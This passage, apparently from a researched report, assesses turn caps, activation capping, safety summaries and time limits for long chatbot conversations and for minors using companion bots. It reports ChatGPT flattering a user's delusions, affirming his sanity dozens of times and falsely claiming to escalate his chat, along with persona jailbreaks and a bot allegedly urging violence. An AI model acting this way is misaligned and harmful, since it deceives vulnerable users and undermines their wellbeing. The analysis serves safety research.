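Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards, so it did not build up with length. Text from an unrelated session caused a similar shift, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than the history of a particular conversation. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of agent steps. The long session had about eight steps per turn. At that rate, even a five-turn cap would allow about 40 steps, which could be too late to prevent the shift.

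The size of the shift is unclear. The main judge put the average across all sessions at 0.165 points, but other judges disagreed about whether it was above or below zero. The models still identified themselves as AI, and a stated preference for Python is harmless. The practical problems were modest, with some models ignoring formatting instructions or writing much longer answers than they should have.

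Ding and colleagues could restore the models' usual manner without a reset by adding an exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange restated that the model was an AI assistant and showed the expected format, which brought nearly all the models close to the top score. Newer models vary widely. In a September 2026 extension of the study, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

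These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, since a model can change its manner without moving much along the Assistant Axis. But they suggest that "coding is stable" is too simple a rule for setting limits.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a model-side fix called activation capping, which keeps the model's position on the axis above a minimum. For activations $h$, an axis $v$ of length one and a minimum $\tau$, the rule is

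$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the current position. If the minimum is 10, the rule adds three units in the assistant's direction when the position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. The rule is therefore a floor, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the method for another purpose, using both floors and true caps to change the content of a model's reasoning.

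The researchers applied the rule at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The best minimum they found was close to the average position of normal assistant replies, so the method probably nudges many ordinary replies as well as unusual ones, although Anthropic's summary of the research describes it as acting only outside the normal range.

Capping reduced harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26–35% of them working. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

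None of the four tests covered fiction or role-play, where holding a model close to its assistant character seems most likely to make it less useful. Under capping, Qwen still played the stock-tip broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on gradual drift by replaying their case studies with the same user messages. The capped Llama recognised the simulated user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The result is encouraging, but a real user might have reacted differently to the new replies, and a handful of replays is too few to show how often capping works.

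Unlike a turn cap, activation capping works from the first reply, continues to work after a reset and doesn't end the conversation. For drift of this kind, it looks like the better approach if it also works on the models people use. Lu and colleagues did not test any leading commercial models, reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each token). Their test conversations involved no real users and lasted at most 15 turns, so it is unknown whether drift would level off or continue over hundreds of turns.

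### Later replications and use in products

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction on Qwen with 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis was nearly identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means the same direction). They did not repeat the experiment on drift during conversations.

Axes extracted in 30 other languages ranged in similarity to the English one from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30, the model's normal position was below the minimum set for English. Capping with the English settings would therefore alter ordinary replies in all these languages, especially those with little training text. A deployer would probably need to calibrate the method for each language.

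A simpler method, which pushes every reply towards the assistant's normal character by a fixed amount, worked across nine languages. At the strongest setting that Yoo and colleagues report, it reduced how often the model gave harmful help under a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%.

Another study, *Many Are My Names* (2026), built a similar direction from the contrast between assistant replies and role-play. It treats this direction as a way to measure movement between the two, not as the only possible representation of the assistant.

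No company appears to have announced a product that uses activation capping, and Lu and colleagues describe production use as an open challenge. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for research on models' internal activity, offer a public demonstration that lets people compare a standard model with a capped one. Deployers could try the method on open-weight models they run themselves, but those renting a closed model through an API would have to wait for its developer to apply it, because they can't change the model's activations.

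## ChatGPT's long conversations: OpenAI's fixes in place of a cap

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, explaining that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

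OpenAI published its post saying that safeguards can weaken in long conversations in August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents allege that the chatbot contributed to his death. OpenAI mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming his, so the post doesn't settle what happened in his conversations. OpenAI also didn't say how often the safeguards fail or at what length they start to weaken, which a deployer would need to know to set a cap.

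The same post describes a problem that a turn cap would make worse by pushing people into new chats more often. If someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another, the model may have no record of the warning. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in the second chat too.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports more than 5,000 exchanges. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

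That is about 14 hours and 240 turns a day. Bing's first daily limit of 50 turns would have prevented roughly four-fifths of those turns, but its June 2023 limit of 300 would not have affected an average day. ChatGPT's flattery also started early. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT gave him the same reassurance each time.

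The free version's usage limit did interrupt him in the first week, but he paid $20 a month to continue. A limit that a user can pay to remove gives little protection to someone who thinks his ideas are worth millions.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that when he applied OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which it had built with MIT and released publicly, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

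Those percentages would mean more with a baseline, since a chat about recipes may also contain plenty of agreement. Even so, thousands of such labels would have been a better reason for OpenAI to examine the conversation than its length alone, because people also have very long chats about software. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler says the classifiers' signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety system. Landymore notes only that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers.

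Brooks could not get help from OpenAI's staff. Once he realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. When he wrote to the support team himself, the first personal reply he received was about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

Adler recommends that companies use their classifiers, staff their support teams properly and make chatbots honest about their abilities. He also suggests gently nudging users to end sessions sooner and start new ones, according to Nolan. This would be a voluntary turn cap, but ChatGPT's memory feature, on by default, brings material from earlier chats into new ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said a fresh chat is therefore "actually not fresh".

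Michigan Public (2026) reported that Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 as part of a group of lawsuits. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote to him but does not establish whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the harm. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

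### Whether another model or a new chat would have helped

The Times gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both models affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

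Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, or about ten turns at most. A short bad history was therefore enough to produce bad replies, and a ten-turn cap could have allowed a similar amount in every session.

Gemini answered very differently when Brooks himself described his discoveries to it in a new conversation, putting the chance that they were real at "approaching 0%". This helped him break free of the delusion. The Times attributes the difference to the fresh start, which is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled. Brooks already had doubts and presented the whole scenario in one message, whereas the excerpts ended partway through the story. He may also have used a different version of Gemini.

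A cap would not reproduce those conditions, because someone whose session ends in the middle of an exciting discovery is more likely to ask the model to continue than to ask whether any of it is true.

### Break reminders and routing

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, three weeks before its statement about degradation. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the user has been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. One of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting", and neither clears the context. The announcement does not state how long a session must last to trigger a reminder, or give any evidence that people stop when they see one.

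Vasan argued that companies should go further and interrupt excessively long conversations, suggest sleep and remind users that the chatbot is not a superhuman intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that when conversations go down "a sort of rabbit hole", the company tries to cut them off or suggest another way of thinking. Vasan saw no sign of this in the parts of Brooks's transcript she read.

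OpenAI's posts about these changes do not directly explain why it did not cap long chats. The August announcement comes closest, saying that OpenAI aims to keep users in control of their time. OpenAI also seems to regard continued conversation as part of the help it offers. A sample ChatGPT reply from October 2025, written for a frightened user after many earlier messages, suggests professional help and then says "Let's keep talking." Andrea Vallone, OpenAI's safety research lead, told the Times that the company wants people to return regularly but not to use ChatGPT for hours on end, so by the company's own account, commercial motives don't fully explain the choice.

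The next measure was routing, which changes the model during a conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before it replies), whichever model the user had chosen. This routing was in use by late October 2025.

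Routing preserves the user's conversation, but it only helps if the second model can resist the influence of the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to do this in the Times test. GPT-5.2 succeeded in the later experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, when it took over Lee's conversation from an older model.

The system also has to detect that something is wrong. Brooks was excited for most of the three weeks, and ChatGPT recognised his distress only after he had seen through the illusion and described the damage to his mental health. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in August. Its example was someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and reinforce the belief.

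### Retraining with clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal replies, rated the models' answers and advised on the approach. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate of the fall in undesired replies in real traffic, clinicians' comparison of the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and an automated grader's comparison of the new GPT-5 with the previous one.

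| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Desired replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Some improvement is likely, since all three methods show one, but its size is uncertain. The clinicians' figures are the most useful because they don't depend on OpenAI's automated grading, and they are also the smallest. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies, which is only moderate agreement, because they were choosing between desirable and undesirable and would have agreed about half the time by chance if the two were equally common. The figures for real traffic may also include the effects of other safeguards that OpenAI was introducing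 at around the same time.

OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from realistic scenarios that were especially likely to make the model fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". A chart in the post covers long conversations in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI says the updated model was safer throughout these conversations and maintained its safety better.

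OpenAI didn't say how long these conversations were, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to whole conversations, one in 20 fails. If it refers to replies and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult requests has a 64% chance of at least one failure. Because the test cases were unusually hard, neither figure is an estimate of the risk in ordinary use.

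Later models could still become less safe as conversations grew longer. GPT-5.4 did so in Moore and colleagues' tests, although they ran it outside ChatGPT and so without some of the product's safeguards.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described a system that keeps earlier warning signs available instead of clearing them as a reset would. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) covers two changes, both meant to address suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

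In a single chat, ChatGPT receives the earlier messages, but it may fail to connect them with a later request that looks ordinary. OpenAI trained it to recognize when an earlier remark changes the meaning of a later one. It can then refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer.

When a conversation contains something that may matter later, a separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. ChatGPT can use the summary when replying in a new chat if it is relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. Mental health experts advised on when to create them and how long ChatGPT should take them into account.

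In principle, a new chat could then drop the model's earlier agreement while keeping the fact that the user was in danger. But ChatGPT's ordinary memory may bring back some of the old conversation, and OpenAI has not reported comparing new chats with and without both features.

The content of the note matters too, since summaries made the models in Aquilina and colleagues' tests less likely to suggest outside help. OpenAI's notes are much narrower, which might avoid this problem, but they don't cover delusions as such. Brooks's conversation might have produced no note, since for most of it he was not talking about hurting himself or anyone else.

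The notes affect far fewer conversations than a cap would. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### How large the reported gains are

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

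OpenAI did not say whether these gains are relative or absolute, and it gave no starting rates. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of cases, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. "Improved by 50%" usually means a relative gain, the smaller of the two.

The figures still limit how high the starting rates could have been, because the final rate cannot exceed 100%. A relative gain of 50%, for instance, is possible only if the starting rate was two-thirds or lower.

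| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate if relative | Highest possible starting rate if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

So before the changes, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. Seven months earlier, in October, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The tests probably differed, which would make the two results compatible. At least some of the October conversations involved open requests for instructions, whereas the May tests concentrated on danger that became clear only gradually. A model can handle one reliably and the other poorly, so a single figure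 for "long conversations" is of little use in judging whether a deployer still needs a limit.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could result from about two-thirds of summaries scoring 4 and the rest 5, or from about one in six scoring 1 and the rest 5, which would be much worse for the users whose summaries were wrong.

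To check for side effects, OpenAI added safety summaries to everyday chats. Replies with and without the summaries were "broadly comparable", and users had no meaningful preference between them. This suggests that the summaries reduce usefulness much less than a turn cap would. But the result doesn't cover people whom the system wrongly marks as dangerous, such as a novelist who asks about a murder and then gets evasive answers for weeks.

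OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own product and chose what to measure and publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warned that AI companies in general are more inclined to publish materials that "reflect positively upon the company". Outside testers can reach harsher conclusions. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Company tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same cases. To estimate how often long chats go wrong in practice, outsiders would need the starting rates, the lengths of the conversations and access to the product with its memory and summaries turned on.

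### The privacy cost of remembering danger

Safety summaries require a model to examine private conversations and keep notes on some of the most sensitive things in them, whereas a turn cap requires no judgement about what someone has written. OpenAI did not give an exact retention period in its announcement or mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, turning off ChatGPT's memory does not disable safety features that use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations. The same applies to temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, though OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

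According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review conversations that automated systems flag, along with relevant patterns of behaviour over time, and OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

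Someone who knows that a disclosure may carry over into later chats might decide not to make it. The system would then lack information it needs, and the person might go without help. OpenAI has not published evidence on how often this happens.

### Ending chats that fixate on violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to close a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the rule covers users of all ages. OpenAI planned to start introducing it within weeks.

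The content of a conversation triggers its end, so one chat could end after a few turns while a harmless one continues for hundreds. Starting a new chat is a less effective way around this control than around a turn cap, because ended chats count towards a pause. Banasiak (2026) points out in *ChatGPT z nowymi ograniczeniami. Wszystko dla naszego dobra* that ChatGPT can also use its short summaries of earlier warning signs in the new chat.

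The announced trigger does not include suicidal thoughts or delusions. There is a good argument for treating those differently, because closing a chat may stop a person who wants help planning an attack but could leave a suicidal person alone in a crisis. The distinction is harder to apply when someone is both delusional and violent, like Alex Taylor, whom Nolan describes. Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage him, but then its safeguards took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

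When a false alarm triggers this rule, the user loses the conversation. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that detecting rare, high-risk conversations means tolerating some false alarms. The company plans to publish its first report in early 2027 on how it detects violence and how well its safeguards work, with further reports every six months.

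## Time limits and break reminders for minors and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot offers an ongoing relationship with a character that can act as a friend, partner or listener. When a teenager spends hours a day with one, parents and regulators worry about dependence and lost sleep as well as what it says. Limits for minors are therefore usually set in hours rather than turns.

Character.AI, whose users have created more than 10 million characters, has the best-known limits. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites reports of teenagers using the service for up to seven hours a day.

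### Character.AI's two-hour limit

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to the company statement quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users, or two million people.

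Character.AI said regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter, and about "how open-ended AI chat in general might affect teens". Better filters could address only the first concern. The company also faced several lawsuits, including one over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after interacting with one of its bots. The US Federal Trade Commission was examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children. Legal pressure probably explains the timing better than any new evidence about hours of use.

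Character.AI's daily limit lasted less than four weeks, so it served mainly to taper use before the ban. Microsoft, by contrast, started Bing with a strict cap and then loosened it. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a milder measure that Character.AI had tried earlier, a reminder to users of all ages after an hour of chat. The later ban suggests that the company no longer thought a reminder was enough, or at least didn't expect regulators to think so.

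Even a permanent two-hour limit would not reliably protect sleep, because a teenager could use both hours after midnight. Closing the chat overnight would protect sleep more directly and still allow use in the afternoon.

### Losing a companion

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of posts in five online communities for companion users, calls Character.AI's ban "a much-needed intervention" but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several people suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but said Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent.

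Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, tried to measure this kind of distress. They listed 30 occasions when a company changed, restricted or closed a companion service, including Character.AI's limits on minors. For 19 of the 30, they collected Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, and used classifiers to label language expressing anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They used three other Reddit communities, including one about films, to account for wider trends.

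In an average case, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed them before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds for stress rose by 5.8%. The rise in stress then faded at a rate that would erase it in about 15 days.

These figures combine full shutdowns, new models and usage limits, so they don't isolate the effect of Character.AI's ban. The result for suicidal language is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change. The classifiers rely on word patterns, so when a restriction follows a teenager's death, people discussing the death could raise the count without being at risk themselves.

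The differences between cases are more useful to a deployer. Some companies gave users practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. Relative to the community's earlier level, the odds of lonely language ended up about 49% higher where companies gave no such help than where they did. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. Character.AI's shrinking allowance gave users a similar warning, so tapering looks better than cutting them off overnight.

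Some users will look for a replacement. When the companion service Soulmate closed, people often tried to recreate their companion on another platform, according to an earlier study of 58 users that Do and colleagues cite. Teenagers can also keep using a service by giving a false age, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people still seemed to be accessing Character.AI. That evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how many do this. But a teenager who moves to a service with weaker filters could be worse off than before the ban, and one who poses as an adult loses whatever protections the service has for minors.

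### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion services to remind minors to take a break. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) covers users of all ages but requires only a notice that they are not communicating with a human. LexBlog lists both laws' effective dates. China followed in July 2026 with rules for services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules exclude customer service, education and work tools.

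| Rule | Who is covered | Interval | What the service must do | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, § 1702 | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | Tell them they are not communicating with a human | 5 November 2025 |
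| China, human-like AI services | Users of emotional companion services | After more than two hours of continuous use | Give a reminder, with further pop-ups at signs of dependency | 15 July 2026 |

Under the California and New York laws, users can keep chatting after a reminder, as they can with ChatGPT's break reminders. Xinhua describes China's two-hour rule as a reminder too, but China also bans some services for minors regardless of how long they use them. CGTN (2026) reported in April, when the government published the rules, that companies may not offer minors virtual partners. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* adds that the ban covers virtual relatives, and that children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like chat.

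California's three-hour interval between reminders is long. Under Character.AI's temporary limit, a teenager would have had to stop an hour before the first reminder was due. A minor who chatted for seven hours without a pause would get two reminders, but might get none if they split those hours into three sessions. The reminder rule in SB 243 applies to "continuing" interactions but doesn't define how long a pause must be before the clock restarts. It also requires the reminder "by default", which seems to let a service allow minors to turn it off.

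California's SB 243 requires break reminders only for users the operator "knows" are minors, which gives services a reason not to ask users their age. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. From July 2027, California will require annual reports on crisis referrals and on how services handle suicidal users. Because the reports won't cover reminders or hours of use, regulators won't be able to tell from them whether users take breaks.

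A notice that the chatbot is not human may do little for users who already know this. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial. One teenager quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) wrote that "the fact that it was just AI made me feel even more isolated". Both studies rely on people who chose to post, but they are a reason to prefer California's wording, which at least includes a suggestion to take a break.

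China's rules had a much larger effect than a two-hour reminder would suggest. The country's two largest AI platforms closed their services for creating custom characters on the day the rules took effect, with ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Millions of users had built relationships with these characters. Adults presumably lost theirs too, although the ban on virtual partners covers only minors.

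### Whether less time would help

Fang and colleagues found a link between heavy daily use and loneliness, but this doesn't prove that the use caused the loneliness. Teenagers' own accounts suggest that loneliness can instead lead to heavy use. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, teenagers commonly moved away from Character.AI once they had new social contact. If making friends reduces chatbot use, heavy users will be lonelier on average even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

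Suppose 20 of 100 teenagers are lonely for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Each of them spends three hours a day with a chatbot, and the other 80 each spend half an hour. The heavy users are then exactly the lonely teenagers. A one-hour cap would cut their use by two-thirds but leave them as lonely as before, or lonelier if the chatbot had comforted them.

Heavy use probably does harm some people, though. The most common reason teenagers gave for wanting to cut down was a growing realisation of how badly the app had affected their lives, and many asked other Reddit users how to quit. A reminder, or a limit they set themselves, could help these teenagers. Either seems less likely to work for a teenager who doesn't want to stop and can dismiss the reminder or open another app.

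A company could measure the effects of daily limits by randomly assigning accounts to different limits, then tracking sleep, loneliness and the use of all chatbots, including competitors'. Character.AI had a good opportunity to do this during its taper, when it could have lowered the limit a week earlier for half of its under-18 users. A week is probably too short for loneliness to change much, but it might be long enough to show whether users slept more or just switched to other chatbots.

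### Replies to children over five turns

Limiting how long a child can use a chatbot does not improve the chatbot's replies during that time. Two Texas families allege in a lawsuit that a Character.AI bot encouraged a child to be violent towards his parents and suggested that killing them could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how replies change when a child keeps asking. They had a model play a child aged 7 to 11 in 100 scenarios and ask five questions in each. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including safe content, emotional support and language suited to the child's age. With $Q_t$ as the average score at turn $t$, they measured the worst fall after the first reply:

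$$\Delta_{\text{peak}} = Q_1 - \min(Q_2, Q_3, Q_4, Q_5).$$

The largest reported fall is 0.959 points. Weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B got steadily worse from turn to turn, while stronger ones, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more stable.

This measure exaggerates the decline because it compares one reply with the worst of four. If scores had no trend and varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average measured fall would still be about 0.3 points. The researchers also fitted a straight line across the five turns, which avoids this problem, and quality still declined on average. Harder questions may explain part of that decline, since in at least some scenarios the simulated child gradually pushed for an explanation unsuitable for its age.

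The decline came mainly from more generic refusals and less emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase. Five turns take a few minutes, so a two-hour limit or a three-hour reminder would come far too late to affect the decline. A three-turn cap would prevent the later replies, but getting no reply at turn four isn't obviously better for a child than getting a cold refusal.

Telling the model the child's age made a bigger difference. In single-question tests, scores averaged 1.667 points higher when the instructions gave the user's age as 7 to 11 than when nothing indicated that the user was a child. In the longer conversations, stating the age raised the scores but did not significantly slow their decline.

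Arif and colleagues also improved a small Llama model by fine-tuning it on replies that had received top marks. Three human annotators compared its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a much larger model and the strongest in the earlier tests. Each annotator preferred the small model's answers in 53 to 56 of 90 cases, and Qwen's in 27 to 37. The benchmark does not cover teenagers, whose use of companion chatbots prompted Character.AI's limits.

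### Finding out who is a minor

A service must know which users are children before it can apply a limit to them or tell the model their age. Character.AI announced an age-assurance system along with its ban, and Jain immediately asked how it would work and protect privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions about the process. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one user had left a service over a face check.

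A service could instead infer age from what people write. Namvarpour and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find posts by people who were probably aged 13 to 17. In an evaluation on 1,000 posts, the model found 74.0% of the posts labelled as written by teenagers, and 95.4% of its picks were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 90.8% imply that it wrongly picked about 1.6% of the other posts.

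At those rates, a service with two million minors and 18 million adults would miss 520,000 of the minors and wrongly restrict about 290,000 adults. A company with months of someone's chats could probably estimate age more accurately than a model reading one Reddit post, but only by analysing those chats. To correct a mistake, an adult might have to hand over an identity document or a face scan. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that this raised questions about what would happen to millions of users' private conversations. Identity documents and face scans would add to the sensitive data at stake.

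These drawbacks are one reason to leave limits to parents. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that many copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

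With parental controls, most adults don't need an age check, but parents have to know what their children use. A parent who has never heard of Character.AI is unlikely to set a time limit on it. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found that on Reddit, parents discussing young people's use of AI mentioned companion platforms roughly half as often as teenagers did. The parents and teenagers weren't from the same families, so this is only a rough sign of what parents miss.

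## What users lose when earlier messages are removed

Limits also affect people whose conversations are going well. When a turn cap ends a session, or software drops old messages to make room, the model no longer receives text the user may still rely on. Huang and colleagues measured this loss by replaying 350 real conversations of five to ten turns to GPT-5.2 and three smaller open-weight models. The conversations covered topics including coding, mathematics, business and creative writing.

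From the second turn onward, each model answered the user's message once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared the replies on quality and whether they stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with more than 90% of them.

| What the model received besides the new message | Closest product choice | Comparable to full history on quality | Comparable on staying on topic |
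|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Compaction | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| The last exchange | A small context limit | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| The user's earlier messages without the replies | No close match | 1 of 4 models | 2 of 4 models |
| Nothing | A reset at a turn cap | None | None |

"Comparable" results can include some loss, because the researchers treated gaps of up to ten percentage points as negligible. Even so, the summaries and the last exchange did well with about an eighth of the context. Summaries often did better than the full history and shortened the median reply by about 25%, partly because the models revisited old answers less.

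GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and the remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without such detail.

The experiment doesn't exactly match real products. The users wrote their messages for a chatbot that had the whole conversation, so a request like "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?" was impossible to fulfil once the history was gone. After a real reset, the user sees an empty chat and can explain the request again. The replies would then be better than in the experiment, but the user would have to do extra work that the experiment didn't measure.

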